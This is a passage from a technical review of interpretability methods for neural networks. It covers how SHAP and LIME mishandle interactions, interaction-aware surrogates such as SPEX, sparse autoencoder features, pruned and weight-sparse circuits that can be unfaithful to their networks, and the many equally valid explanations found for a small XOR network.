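A global linear surrogate has one weight per input for the whole dataset. Two older methods, LIME and SHAP, explain one output at a time. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017.

For a text, both methods can work by masking, which means replacing some of the words with a placeholder and running the network again. Let zᵢ be 1 if word i stays and 0 if it is masked, and let v(z) be the network's output. Both methods fit an additive surrogate

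g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

by choosing the φs that minimise Σ w(z)·(v(z) − g(z))². They differ in w(z), the weight on each masked version of the text:

- **LIME:** w(z) falls exponentially with distance from the original text, so lightly masked versions count most. A penalty on the size of the φs sets many of them to zero.
- **SHAP:** w(z) = (n − 1) / (C(n,s)·s·(n − s)), where n is the number of words, s is the number kept, and C(n,s) is the number of ways to choose them. The fit must also be exact for the original text and for the fully masked one.

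SHAP gives the most weight to versions with almost all or almost none of the words masked. The resulting φᵢ is the Shapley value from game theory. It is the average change in the output when word i is restored, taken over all the orders in which the words could be restored one at a time. A text of n words has 2ⁿ masked versions, so in practice both methods use a sample.

Neither method has a term for an interaction, so its effect has to go somewhere else. Suppose that the output contains the product z1·z2, which contributes 1 when both words are present and nothing otherwise. The credit that each word receives depends on the weighting:

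| Weighting of the masked versions | Credit per word for z1·z2 | Credit per word for z1·z2·z3 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| all versions equally | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| each word kept with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The last row approximates LIME without its penalty. Multiplying a version's weight by the same factor below 1 for each additional masked word is equivalent to keeping each word independently with some probability above one half. All three rows correctly solve a least-squares problem, but each turns a joint effect into separate effects whose size depends on a setting unrelated to the network.

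The credit can also have a misleading sign. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", for which additive methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. Suppose that each of the two words lowers the score by 1 and that having both adds a further 4. SHAP then gives each word −1 + 4/2 = +1. An analyst might conclude that the network treats "fails" as praise. The positive sign for "fails" is right only when "never" is also present, just as the fitted signs in System 2 were right only when species 2 was present.

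Some interactions have no effect on SHAP scores. If the output is 1 when two words are both present or both masked, and 0 otherwise, SHAP gives both words a score of 0, even though the output depends only on them. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) writes the output as a sum of terms, each of which multiplies the signs of a set of inputs, with −1 for an input that is present and +1 for a masked one. Its conversion formulas show that, in general, terms with an even number of inputs contribute nothing to the Shapley values.

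*Beyond feature attribution* (2026) warns that because additive explanations absorb interactions in this way, users may think that a model evaluates each feature independently. An obvious remedy is to raise the order of the surrogate. *TT-FSI* (2026) describes a version of SHAP's weighted regression with terms up to any chosen order, which reproduces the network's outputs exactly if they contain no larger interactions. If they do, the problem returns one level up. When all masked versions count equally, the best pairwise fit to z1·z2·z3 is

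g = ½·(z1·z2 + z1·z3 + z2·z3) − ¼·(z1 + z2 + z3) + 1/8

Its R squared is 6/7, or about 0.86. An analyst would see three pairwise effects that don't exist and three words that seem to lower the output by themselves.

The errors can also affect inputs that take no part in the interactions. *SAILS* (2026) uses surrogates to classify pairwise interactions by their shape. When the test functions included higher-order interactions, one of its two measures of shape became considerably worse, even for features outside those interactions. In the noise-free ecological fits, by contrast, the errors stayed in the equations with missing terms.

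### How much interactions add in language models

A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so fitting every interaction soon becomes infeasible. SPEX assumes that only a few matter. It uses an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy signals, to choose which words to mask, then identifies the sets of words with large effects from the network's outputs.

Kang and colleagues compared several surrogates by their R squared on new, randomly masked texts. The reviews are film reviews that a classifier rates as positive or negative. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and there they masked whole sentences. A dash means that the method was too slow to run:

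| Texts | LIME | SHAP | Pairwise | Three-way | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reviews, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 | – | 0.93 |
| reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | −17.31 | – | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

On short reviews, pairwise terms close most of the gap between an additive surrogate and a nearly perfect one. They work much less well on HotpotQA, where an answer may depend on three sentences at once. On the longest reviews, even SPEX leaves 29% of the variance unexplained.

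The negative scores mean SHAP predicts worse than a constant would, but the test puts it at a disadvantage. Random masking removes about half of the words, while SHAP gives most weight to texts with very few or very many words masked. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are designed to add up to the output for the original text, not to predict outputs for masked ones.

The test itself also has a problem, because a review with half its words missing is unlike anything people normally give a classifier. Molnar and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods that shuffle correlated inputs, which creates combinations absent from the training data. A surrogate that fits masked reviews well might still fail on reworded ones.

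Kang and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3.2 3B a puzzle about a runaway trolley that is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The puzzle ends with an irrelevant remark that the reader hasn't stretched yet. The model answered correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 runs. SHAP gave its most negative scores to words such as "pulling" and "lever", and positive scores to the words around them. SPEX, by contrast, gave many words in the final remark negative scores of their own. Deleting the remark, a direct check on these scores, raised accuracy to 20.8%, which supports SPEX's account. But this is only one puzzle, and the model still got it wrong most of the time without the remark, so the remark was not the main cause of the errors.

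SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the network to explain one output when there are 100 inputs. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. It first fits boosted decision trees, a sum of small trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It then extracts the interactions from the trees. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's R squared was on average about 15% to 25% higher than that of an additive fit. Removing the inputs it selected as influential also changed the output over 20% more than removing those the additive fit selected.

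This efficiency comes from assuming that large interactions are accompanied by smaller ones among the same inputs. Butler and colleagues tested this assumption on a review classifier and an image-caption model. On average, more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one input from one of the strongest interactions were also among the strongest. But they took the interactions from SPEX surrogates with an R squared above 0.9, so the evidence covers only cases that another surrogate already described well. In simulations with large interactions and no smaller ones, the trees did poorly.

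ProxySPEX also discards the weakest interactions to keep its explanations short. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces a successor, ProxySHAP, that avoids this step. As ProxySPEX keeps more interactions, its results approach those of ProxySHAP, but it also becomes much slower.

Butler and colleagues say their method shows which combinations of inputs matter, and they treat how the network computes with them as a separate question. They also applied it to attention heads, the internal components of a language model that move information between positions in the text. They switched off random subsets of the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, recorded the model's accuracy on history questions, and fitted surrogates to 5,000 such results. They then used the surrogates to decide which heads to keep. At every level tested,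 the heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy on new questions than those chosen with an additive surrogate. A ProxySPEX surrogate can show that certain heads matter jointly, but not what any of them computes.

### Combining the effects of internal features

Researchers often describe a language model's internal state in terms of features. They obtain these from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction and strength. This sum nearly equals the original activation, but the features' effects on the output don't necessarily add up. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether they do on three language models and six behaviours, such as copying a name or making a verb agree with its subject.

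For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest features at one layer. They subtracted the contributions of some of them, left the rest of the activation unchanged, ran the remaining layers, and recorded a score for the behaviour. With S for the set of features kept, they fitted two surrogates to the scores:

- first-order: a(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the features in S
- pairwise: the same, plus Σ θᵢⱼ, summed over the pairs in S

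The additive surrogate has 17 coefficients and the pairwise surrogate has 137. Ma and colleagues fitted each one to 256 of the 65,536 possible subsets of the 16 features and tested it on another 128. They measured how well each surrogate ranked the test subsets by score, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ordering. They also counted sign errors, in which the surrogate wrongly predicts whether a subset scores higher or lower than the full set. A sign error therefore concerns a combination of features, not a single coefficient.

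| Model and behaviour | Ranking, first-order | Ranking, pairwise | Sign errors, first-order | Sign errors, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, simple copying | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.089 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-3 4B, comparing numbers | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Mistral-7B, simple copying | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, gendered pronouns | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.100 | 0.061 |

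The pairwise surrogate did better on both measures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, and the average ranking score rose from 0.978 to 0.996. When Ma and colleagues replaced its 120 pairwise terms with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms, the predictions were worse in every combination, so the extra coefficients alone do not explain the improvement.

For simple copying in Gemma, the first-order surrogate typically left less than 4% of the variance unexplained, yet it got the direction of change wrong for about one subset in eleven. Some of these cases are probably near-ties, where a tiny error can flip the sign. Comparing each subset with the full set of 16 features may also contribute, because a random subset contains about eight features and the full set lies at the edge of the fitted range. The effects of missing pairwise terms can partly cancel in a typical subset but accumulate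 when every feature is present, and the resulting error in the full-set prediction shifts every comparison.

How additive a network looks also depends on the features used to describe it. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 features with random mixtures of them that had the same total contribution and spanned the same space. The first-order surrogate then left more variance unexplained in all 18 combinations. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the unexplained share rose from 2% to 12%, although the network had not changed. A good additive fit also does not show that the later layers are linear, since they may behave linearly on the tested subsets and nonlinearly elsewhere.

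Additivity was much weaker in an experiment on steering, which means adding feature directions to a network's activations to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 difficult exam questions under 1,024 combinations of the directions. The first-order surrogate ranked the combinations with a score of 0.587 and left 64% of the variance unexplained. Adding pairwise terms raised the score to 0.779 and reduced the unexplained variance to 39%. The improvement was uneven across the 14 subjects, and in law the pairwise surrogate was clearly worse than the first-order one. With only 100 questions per subject, the pairwise surrogate may have been fitting noise.

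Even the direction of a single feature's effect can be hard to recover. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 sparse autoencoder features with the measured effects of steering them. With a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the features, SHAP's scores correlated at 0.256 with the size of the effects and −0.054 with their direction. The probe's own weights correlated at 0.410 with direction. With a nonlinear classifier, SHAP tracked size about as well, but none of the methods tested reliably tracked direction.

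### Using an open model to explain a closed one

Companies often let outsiders see only their models' outputs, so researchers study open models, whose weights are public, and hope that the findings carry over. Chlenski and colleagues designed their comparison of language models to test whether they do. They compared predictions, the effects of deletions (which they call attributions), and a third level, mechanism, which covers internal quantities such as how far a model's final internal state moves after a deletion.

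When an open model stands in for a closed one, the two models' predictions agree more than their attributions, as reported earlier for all pairs of models. On BoolQ, with sentences deleted, the median squared correlation for these pairs was 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for attributions. Across all the benchmarks, predictions agreed more than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

As with the earlier figures, pooling questions with different answers inflates the prediction score. Chlenski and colleagues also looked only at questions that both models answered correctly, separately for "true" and "false". Attributions then scored higher than predictions, reversing the order, with medians of 0.559 and 0.214 on the "true" questions and 0.508 and 0.197 on the "false" ones. Two models can therefore respond similarly to deletions even when their degrees of confidence have little in common.

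Agreement inside the models did not reliably carry over to attributions either. For these models, the change in log-odds after a deletion can be written as

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v)

Here Δz is the change in the final internal state, and v is the direction in that state that separates the two answers. Between open models, the median agreement was 0.843 for the size of the change, ‖Δz‖, but only 0.201 for its alignment with the answer direction, cos(Δz, v). When single words were deleted, the agreement on alignment fell to 0.019. The models' states moved by similar amounts, but the movements didn't affect the answer in the same way. These quantities all summarize internal activity, so even high agreement would not show that two models carry out the same steps.

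The open model's attributions predicted a second model's attributions better than any of these internal measurements did. Their median agreement across all pairs was 0.451, compared with 0.257 for alignment, the best internal measurement. An analyst who wants to know which sentence influenced a closed model should therefore start by deleting sentences from the open model's prompt.

How well this works depends on the question. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage had the most influence on GPT-4o. In the third of cases where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time. Choosing by word overlap succeeded 63% of the time, and choosing at random 29%. In the remaining cases, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Selecting the questions on which the surrogate was most confident did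 not improve the success rate for any of the twelve pairs of models they tested.

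## Simplified copies made by cutting parts of a network away

The surrogates described so far are separate models fitted to a network's outputs. Researchers can also simplify the network itself, by discarding some of its internal detail or removing most of its units. Everything left in such a copy comes from the original, but the copy may work differently, because each part of a network responds to what the other parts send it and its role may change when they are gone. Researchers also have to choose what to remove, and they usually base the choice on how well the copy does on one set of data.

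### A network that matches brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024, first posted in 2023). They trained small networks on strings of correctly matched and nested brackets, such as ([]{}). The training strings used 20 types of bracket and had a maximum depth of 10, meaning that no more than 10 brackets were open at once. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket and give the same type. In their tests, they counted only closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners.

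The networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, with two attention layers. In an attention layer, each position in the text produces three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. It then averages the values, weighted by those percentages. In these networks, the first layer computed the depth at each position, and the second used the depth to attend to the most recent unmatched bracket.

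Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions:** They collected the keys and queries for 1,000 training strings and found the few directions that account for most of the variation among them, known as the leading singular vectors. They then discarded everything in the keys and queries that lay outside those directions.
- **Clustering:** They sorted the keys and queries into groups and replaced each one with the centre of its nearest group.
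- **One-hot attention:** They gave 100% of the attention to the highest-scoring position.

All three make the layer easier to interpret, because an analyst can plot a few dimensions or list a few groups. Each also produces a working copy of the network, so the analyst can compare the copy's predictions with the original's.

The comparison used several sets of 20,000 strings. Strings with familiar structures had the same sequence of opening and closing brackets as a training string but different bracket types. For example, {()} and ([]) have the same structure. Other sets contained strings with new structures or with brackets nested more than 10 deep. The original network was almost perfect on new structures and about 75% accurate on the deeper strings.

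With only four dimensions left, the copy made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of familiar structures. On new structures, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost all correct. Clustering produced the same pattern. An analyst who tested the four-dimensional copy only on familiar structures would have thought the copy was complete and expected the network to fail on strings that the network handles well.

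The errors suggest what the copies lose. One of the strongest directions in the keys and queries separates odd depths from even ones. A copy that kept only this direction might always choose the most recent opening bracket at an odd or even depth, as required. It would complete ([]) correctly, because the two opening brackets are at depths 1 and 2. In ([{}]), however, it would match the final bracket with the curly one at depth 3 instead of the round one at depth 1. Both the original network and an eight-dimensional copy made this kind of mistake at moderate depths, attending to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow, so the copy helps to explain some of the original's mistakes. But the copy did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

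The leading singular vectors describe the directions in which keys and queries vary on the training strings, but the network needs other directions for new kinds of strings. The ecological fit to System 2 failed in a similar way, because it was accurate only within the plane of the community's cycle.

The copy with one-hot attention had the opposite problem. It matched the original closely on familiar and new structures but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. In some of those strings, the original gives the right bracket the most attention but spreads too much over the others, so its prediction is wrong. The copy puts all its attention on the right bracket and avoids the mistake. Anyone relying on the copy would overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting, and the close match on new structures would have given them false confidence.

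### Which features the copies lose

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger networks, which had four layers of four attention heads each and were trained to predict the next character in Java functions. They reduced the dimensions of one head at a time and measured how often the copy's prediction matched the original's, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was lower for functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than for Java functions. It was not noticeably lower for Java functions nested more deeply than those in the training data. In code written by people, other clues in the text often indicate which bracket comes next, so reducing a single head's dimensions may matter less than it does in random strings.

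The gap between Java and the other languages also depended on the type of character. With 16 of each head's 64 dimensions left, it was largest for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. It was smaller for spaces and keywords, which a network can often predict from the last few characters. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The discarded dimensions apparently helped it tell many names apart, which it must do to copy the right one.

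The researchers offer two explanations for these gaps. The data used to find the directions or groups may have lacked some feature, in which case more varied data should help. Or the feature may have been present but weak. Features that are rare or hard to compute can account for little of the variation among keys and queries even when the network needs them, so a method that keeps the largest variation would discard them.

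Neither explanation fits one-hot attention, which does not depend on any data. Its error came from leaving out the spread of attention, which had made no difference on the familiar strings. In all these cases, nothing in the familiar data showed that the missing part was needed.

Each of these copies altered only one component of a small network. Friedman and colleagues expected that simplifying a whole circuit at once might cause larger divergences.

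### Small circuits in networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI went much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), cutting networks down to a handful of nodes. They first trained networks that should be easier to take apart. In an ordinary, or dense, network, each unit connects to thousands of others. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over roughly the first half of training, until each unit had only a few connections.

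They trained these networks on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for a circuit. A node here is one activation at one of several places in a layer, and the search works as follows:

1. Give every node a switch that is either on or off for all texts.
2. Fix each node that is off at its average activation over the training text.
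3. Adjust the switches to minimise the task loss plus a small charge for every node that is on. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer.
4. Keep just enough nodes to reach a fixed target loss.
5. Rescale the final output scores, because the circuit's probabilities are often badly calibrated.

The whole search also has settings of its own, which they tuned separately for each network and task by running it 256 times.

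At equal overall performance on code, the circuits from sparse networks had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from dense ones. The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. Two units in the first layer detect a quotation mark and its type. An attention head in a later layer then finds this mark and copies its type to the end of the string. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), these connections are sufficient for the task, because the circuit still works when the rest of the network is removed, and necessary, because the network fails without them.

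A circuit could pass both tests and still misrepresent what its nodes do in the full network. Deleting a node shows that the network depends on it, but not what it does. Running the circuit alone shows what the node does, but with different inputs from those it receives in the full network.

Gao and colleagues have better evidence for some of their circuits. In the circuit for quotation marks, the attention head's query seemed to be constant, so they replaced it with a constant in the full network and measured the effect on all kinds of code. This raised the loss only 18% as much as setting the query to zero did. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, one channel averages a signal over the whole text. This suggested that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. The full network did make this mistake, and so did dense networks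 of similar ability. Predicting a failure on unusual inputs is a much harder test of a circuit than achieving a low loss on the task.

Gao and colleagues did not claim that the circuits were fully faithful, and the circuits did not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. This test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other texts, rather than with its average, and swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Gao and colleagues argued that using averages was still unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because pushing a network into an unusual state should harm its performance far more often than it helps. That expectation is reasonable for nodes chosen at random, but the search selects sets of nodes for their low loss, so it will tend to find the cases where the unusual state helps.

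### Circuits that do not match their networks

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) reported several such exceptions. Drori trained two-layer sparse networks on simple stories and extracted circuits for three tasks. In one, the network continues a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". On two of the tasks, the sparse networks had clearly smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, the advantage was smaller, and one of the three sparse networks didn't have it.

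Drori then replaced the correct answers with nonsense words, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, so that a sentence would read "when leo went to the woods, is". A circuit of about 30 nodes reached a loss below 0.05, which means it gave the nonsense word a probability of more than 95% on average. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference suggests that real behaviour is easier to find, but 30 nodes is still few enough that an analyst might have published the circuit as an explanation.

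The task's small size is probably part of the reason. It uses only ten names, and a network trained on stories already distinguishes male names from female ones. The search only has to find a circuit that connects that distinction to two new words, and a network with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ possible circuits of 30 nodes.

The circuit for the ordinary task was wrong in a subtler way. In the full network, an attention head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The circuit contains no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attends equally to every word. It still picks up the gender of the name, because the value nodes in the circuit are active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. An analyst would conclude that the head averages over the sentence, when it actually attends selectively to the name. The two mechanisms would produce different predictions if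 another word in the sentence also activated those value nodes.

Drori also found nodes whose activity changed after pruning. One was positive on male names in the full network but negative on female names in the circuit. In both networks, the node is higher for male names than for female ones, so the difference might be mostly a shift in its baseline. The other examples are more convincing cases of misattribution. In a circuit for choosing pronouns, the final activation of one node indicated the gender of the first name in the sentence, but in the full network it did not depend on that name at all. In another circuit, a node detected questions, but it did not detect them in the full network.

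### Two rules that the data cannot separate

Drori's clearest result comes from sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name. In all the sentences used to find the circuits, the two people had opposite genders, so two different rules gave the right answer:

| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
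|---|---|---|---|
| male | female | him | him |
| female | male | her | her |
| male | male | him | her |
| female | female | her | him |

The full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender, so it must rely mainly on the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached a low loss. Many of them gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, so they had the second rule, which the full network did not have.

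This resembles the earlier example in which x2 always equalled x3, because the gender of the first name determines that of the second. The random starting point determines which name the behaviour is attributed to. Small networks can also contain several complete circuits for one behaviour, but here the full network's answers on same-gender sentences are enough to reject the second rule.

The network may not follow the first rule perfectly either. It gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender sentences, compared with 0.81 on the others. If the effects of the two names on the log-odds were additive, those figures would imply that the first name had between five and six times as much influence as the second. Some of the circuits with the wrong rule might then have isolated a real but minor influence that could be mistaken for the whole mechanism. Drori did not test this.

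### How a few nodes can score so well

Drori traced part of the problem to layer normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal state to a standard size. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right word, for a total of 5, and the whole state has length 10. Rescaling the state to length 1 reduces that total to 0.5. A circuit that keeps only five of those nodes adds 0.5 before rescaling. But with almost everything else removed, the state's length may be just 0.6. Rescaling then raises the 0.5 to 0.83, so the five nodes favour the right word more strongly than all 50 did in the full network.

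When Drori fixed the rescaling at the values from the full network, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. Their behaviour on same-gender sentences improved in the larger of two networks but worsened in the smaller one. Drori suspected that the search settings, which were tuned once per network and task, might explain the difference, but either way normalisation cannot be the only cause.

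A commenter on the post suggested a more general one. A search that can remove any nodes can remove sets of nodes that matter individually but whose effects cancel out. The commenter had seen similar results in circuits made from learned components of a network's weights.

The critique does not show that the circuits published by Gao and colleagues are wrong. Drori's networks were much smaller, and the tasks involved English sentences instead of code. Drori also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values, because this usually produced smaller circuits. Another commenter, who called the evidence on changed roles "very crisp", had generally found that averages produced smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing between "he" and "she".

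### What the score rewards

In both the bracket experiments and the pruned circuits, the data used to choose or check the copy were too narrow to reveal the error. Four dimensions are enough for familiar bracket structures, and either pronoun rule is enough for sentences about a man and a woman. A low score on such data cannot show that anything is missing, and favoring smaller copies then removes whatever is not needed to fit the data.

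The search for circuits also doesn't measure fidelity, because its loss compares the circuit's outputs with the correct answers instead of the network's outputs. That is why the nonsense task was possible. If the target had been the full network's prediction, a circuit that answered "when" would have scored badly. Changing the target would not remove the wrong pronoun rule, however, because both rules mostly agree with the network on opposite-gender sentences. Fixing the pronoun circuits therefore requires different sentences as well as a different target. Friedman and colleagues compared their copies with the original network, and the copies still failed on new strings.

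Another check is to intervene inside the network. The commenter who described cancelling effects proposed letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to leave on, to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that works only when exactly the right nodes are removed would then fail. Because an unrestricted adversary could also break faithful circuits by exploiting noise, the adversary must use the same choice of nodes for a whole batch of texts. Even this check might not separate the two pronoun rules, because on opposite-gender sentences the nodes left on would tend to support the same answer.

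*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) applied some of these corrections to image classifiers. For each of 100 types of object, Zhang searched for the nodes that reproduce the network's own decisions, and prevented normalisation from amplifying a reduced state. The circuits agreed with their networks on about 90% of test images, but they were very large even after Zhang trimmed them to a common level of fidelity. Those in the original network contained an average of about 11,000 nodes, or 15% of its 74,160.

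Zhang then examined versions of the network with 70% or 90% of their weights removed after training. Their circuits contained far fewer weights but slightly more nodes (15.6% to 15.9%), so removing weights did not make the decisions simpler. This is consistent with the smaller circuits that Gao and colleagues found, because their networks were trained with the limit on weights and could adapt to it. The procedure still has a large effect on the results. In one comparison on 20 types of object, just sorting the images by type during the search increased the difference in circuit size from about 1.5 percentage points to 6.1.

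Zhang also ran a test that the circuit search had not optimised for. Removing 70% of the weights without any retraining reduced the network's accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring the removed weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across all 100 types of object, restoring the weights in an object's own circuit undid 93% or 81% of the damage, depending on how Zhang chose the weights to remove. Restoring the same number of weights from elsewhere undid at most 42%. The circuits therefore contain much of what each decision depends on, although the test does not show what their nodes compute.

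### Sparse training without the pruning

Drori said that the results count against the search for circuits, not against sparse training. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later supported this distinction in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They used the networks of both Gao and Drori but did not extract circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero, found where in a large collection of text the predictions changed, and asked a language model to describe those places in a short program. For example, zeroing one weight changed the predictions at the words "import" and "from" in Python code.

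To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the program said it mattered, and then did the reverse. A good description should preserve at least 75% of the weight's effect in the first case and at most 25% in the second, and it must apply to no more than half of the text. They chose the best of about 100 candidate descriptions for each weight. This is also selection by score on one set of data, so they repeated the test on new text:

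| Network | Weights passing on the original text | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. On the original text, the dense networks looked about a third to three-fifths as interpretable as the sparse ones, but almost none of their descriptions passed the strictest test. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two networks, which share an architecture and training data. The gap between them grew from less than twofold on the original text to more than sixfold on the strictest test. Sparse training seems to make some individual weights easier to describe.

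Those descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. All the new text was also of the same kind as the old, and most weights in the sparse networks still had no reliable description. The method is far from practical for large models. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that keeping sparse networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

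## Small networks whose explanations can all be listed

A search like the one that produced the pruned circuits returns one circuit per run, and even 100 runs can't show how many others would have scored just as well. In a network with only a few units, researchers can check every candidate. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (February 2025) to find out whether only one explanation meets the usual standards for a good one.

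### Two ways to search

The main example is a network that computes XOR, a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, which makes 18 connections: six into the first hidden layer, nine between the hidden layers and three to the output. A circuit either keeps or cuts each connection, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible circuits. A computer can easily try all of them on all four input pairs.

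Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies that researchers also use on larger networks. One is to find a circuit and interpret it. The circuit error is how much the circuit's outputs, with the rest of the network removed, differ from the full network's, so a perfect circuit has an error of 0. To interpret a circuit, the analyst treats each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by deciding which of its activations count as 0 and which as 1. This mapping is consistent if the same gate values at one step always lead to the same values at the next.

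A smaller XOR network, made up for this report, shows what consistency rules out. Its two hidden units are s = r(a + b) and t = r(a + b − 1), where a and b are the inputs and r again replaces negative values with zero. The output is s − 2t.

| Inputs | s | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If activations of 1 and 2 both count as a logical 1, then s is an OR gate, t is an AND gate, and the network computes "s and not t". If only an activation of 2 counts as a logical 1, s becomes an AND gate. This mapping is inconsistent because both gates are 0 for the inputs (0,0) and (0,1), yet the network's outputs for those inputs differ. If only an activation of 1 counts as a logical 1, s becomes an XOR gate by itself, and the mapping is consistent again. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 also turns t from an AND gate into a NAND gate,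 and the same swap works for s. If each unit has to take both values, there are eight consistent interpretations.

The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. For XOR, an algorithm might compute two intermediate values, "either" (at least one input is 1) and "both" (both inputs are 1), and output 1 when "either" is 1 and "both" is 0. To check whether certain units carry the value "both", the analyst performs an interchange intervention, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another:

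1. Run the network on (0,1) and record the activations of those units. In the algorithm, "both" is 0 for this input.
2. Start a new run on (1,1). Here "either" and "both" are 1, so the output should normally be 0.
3. Replace the units' activations with the recorded ones and let the run continue.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction. With "either" at 1 and "both" at 0, the algorithm gives 1.

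The network passes if it also outputs 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The copied activations come from real inputs, whereas an ablation may set a unit to a value it never normally takes.

The test can tell some algorithms apart. Another way to compute XOR is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The value "only the first" is 0 for both (0,1) and (1,1), so copying it from the (0,1) run into the (1,1) run should leave the output at 0. No group of units can therefore pass the test perfectly as "only the first" and also as "both".

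### How many explanations passed

Both strategies produced many perfect explanations of the same XOR network. Méloux and colleagues found more than 80 circuits with zero error, averaging over 500 consistent interpretations each. Starting from algorithms, they found more than 150 minimal mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. More than one algorithm fitted the network, and a single algorithm could fit it in several places. Larger networks had more explanations. Training a network on several logic gates at once changed the number of explanations but did not generally reduce it to one.

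*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, notes that many incompatible circuits remained even after selection for both accuracy and minimal size, and that the exhaustive search found many explanations for random networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) points out that common benchmarks for language models reward the smallest circuit that performs well, which presupposes that smaller circuits converge on one essential mechanism.

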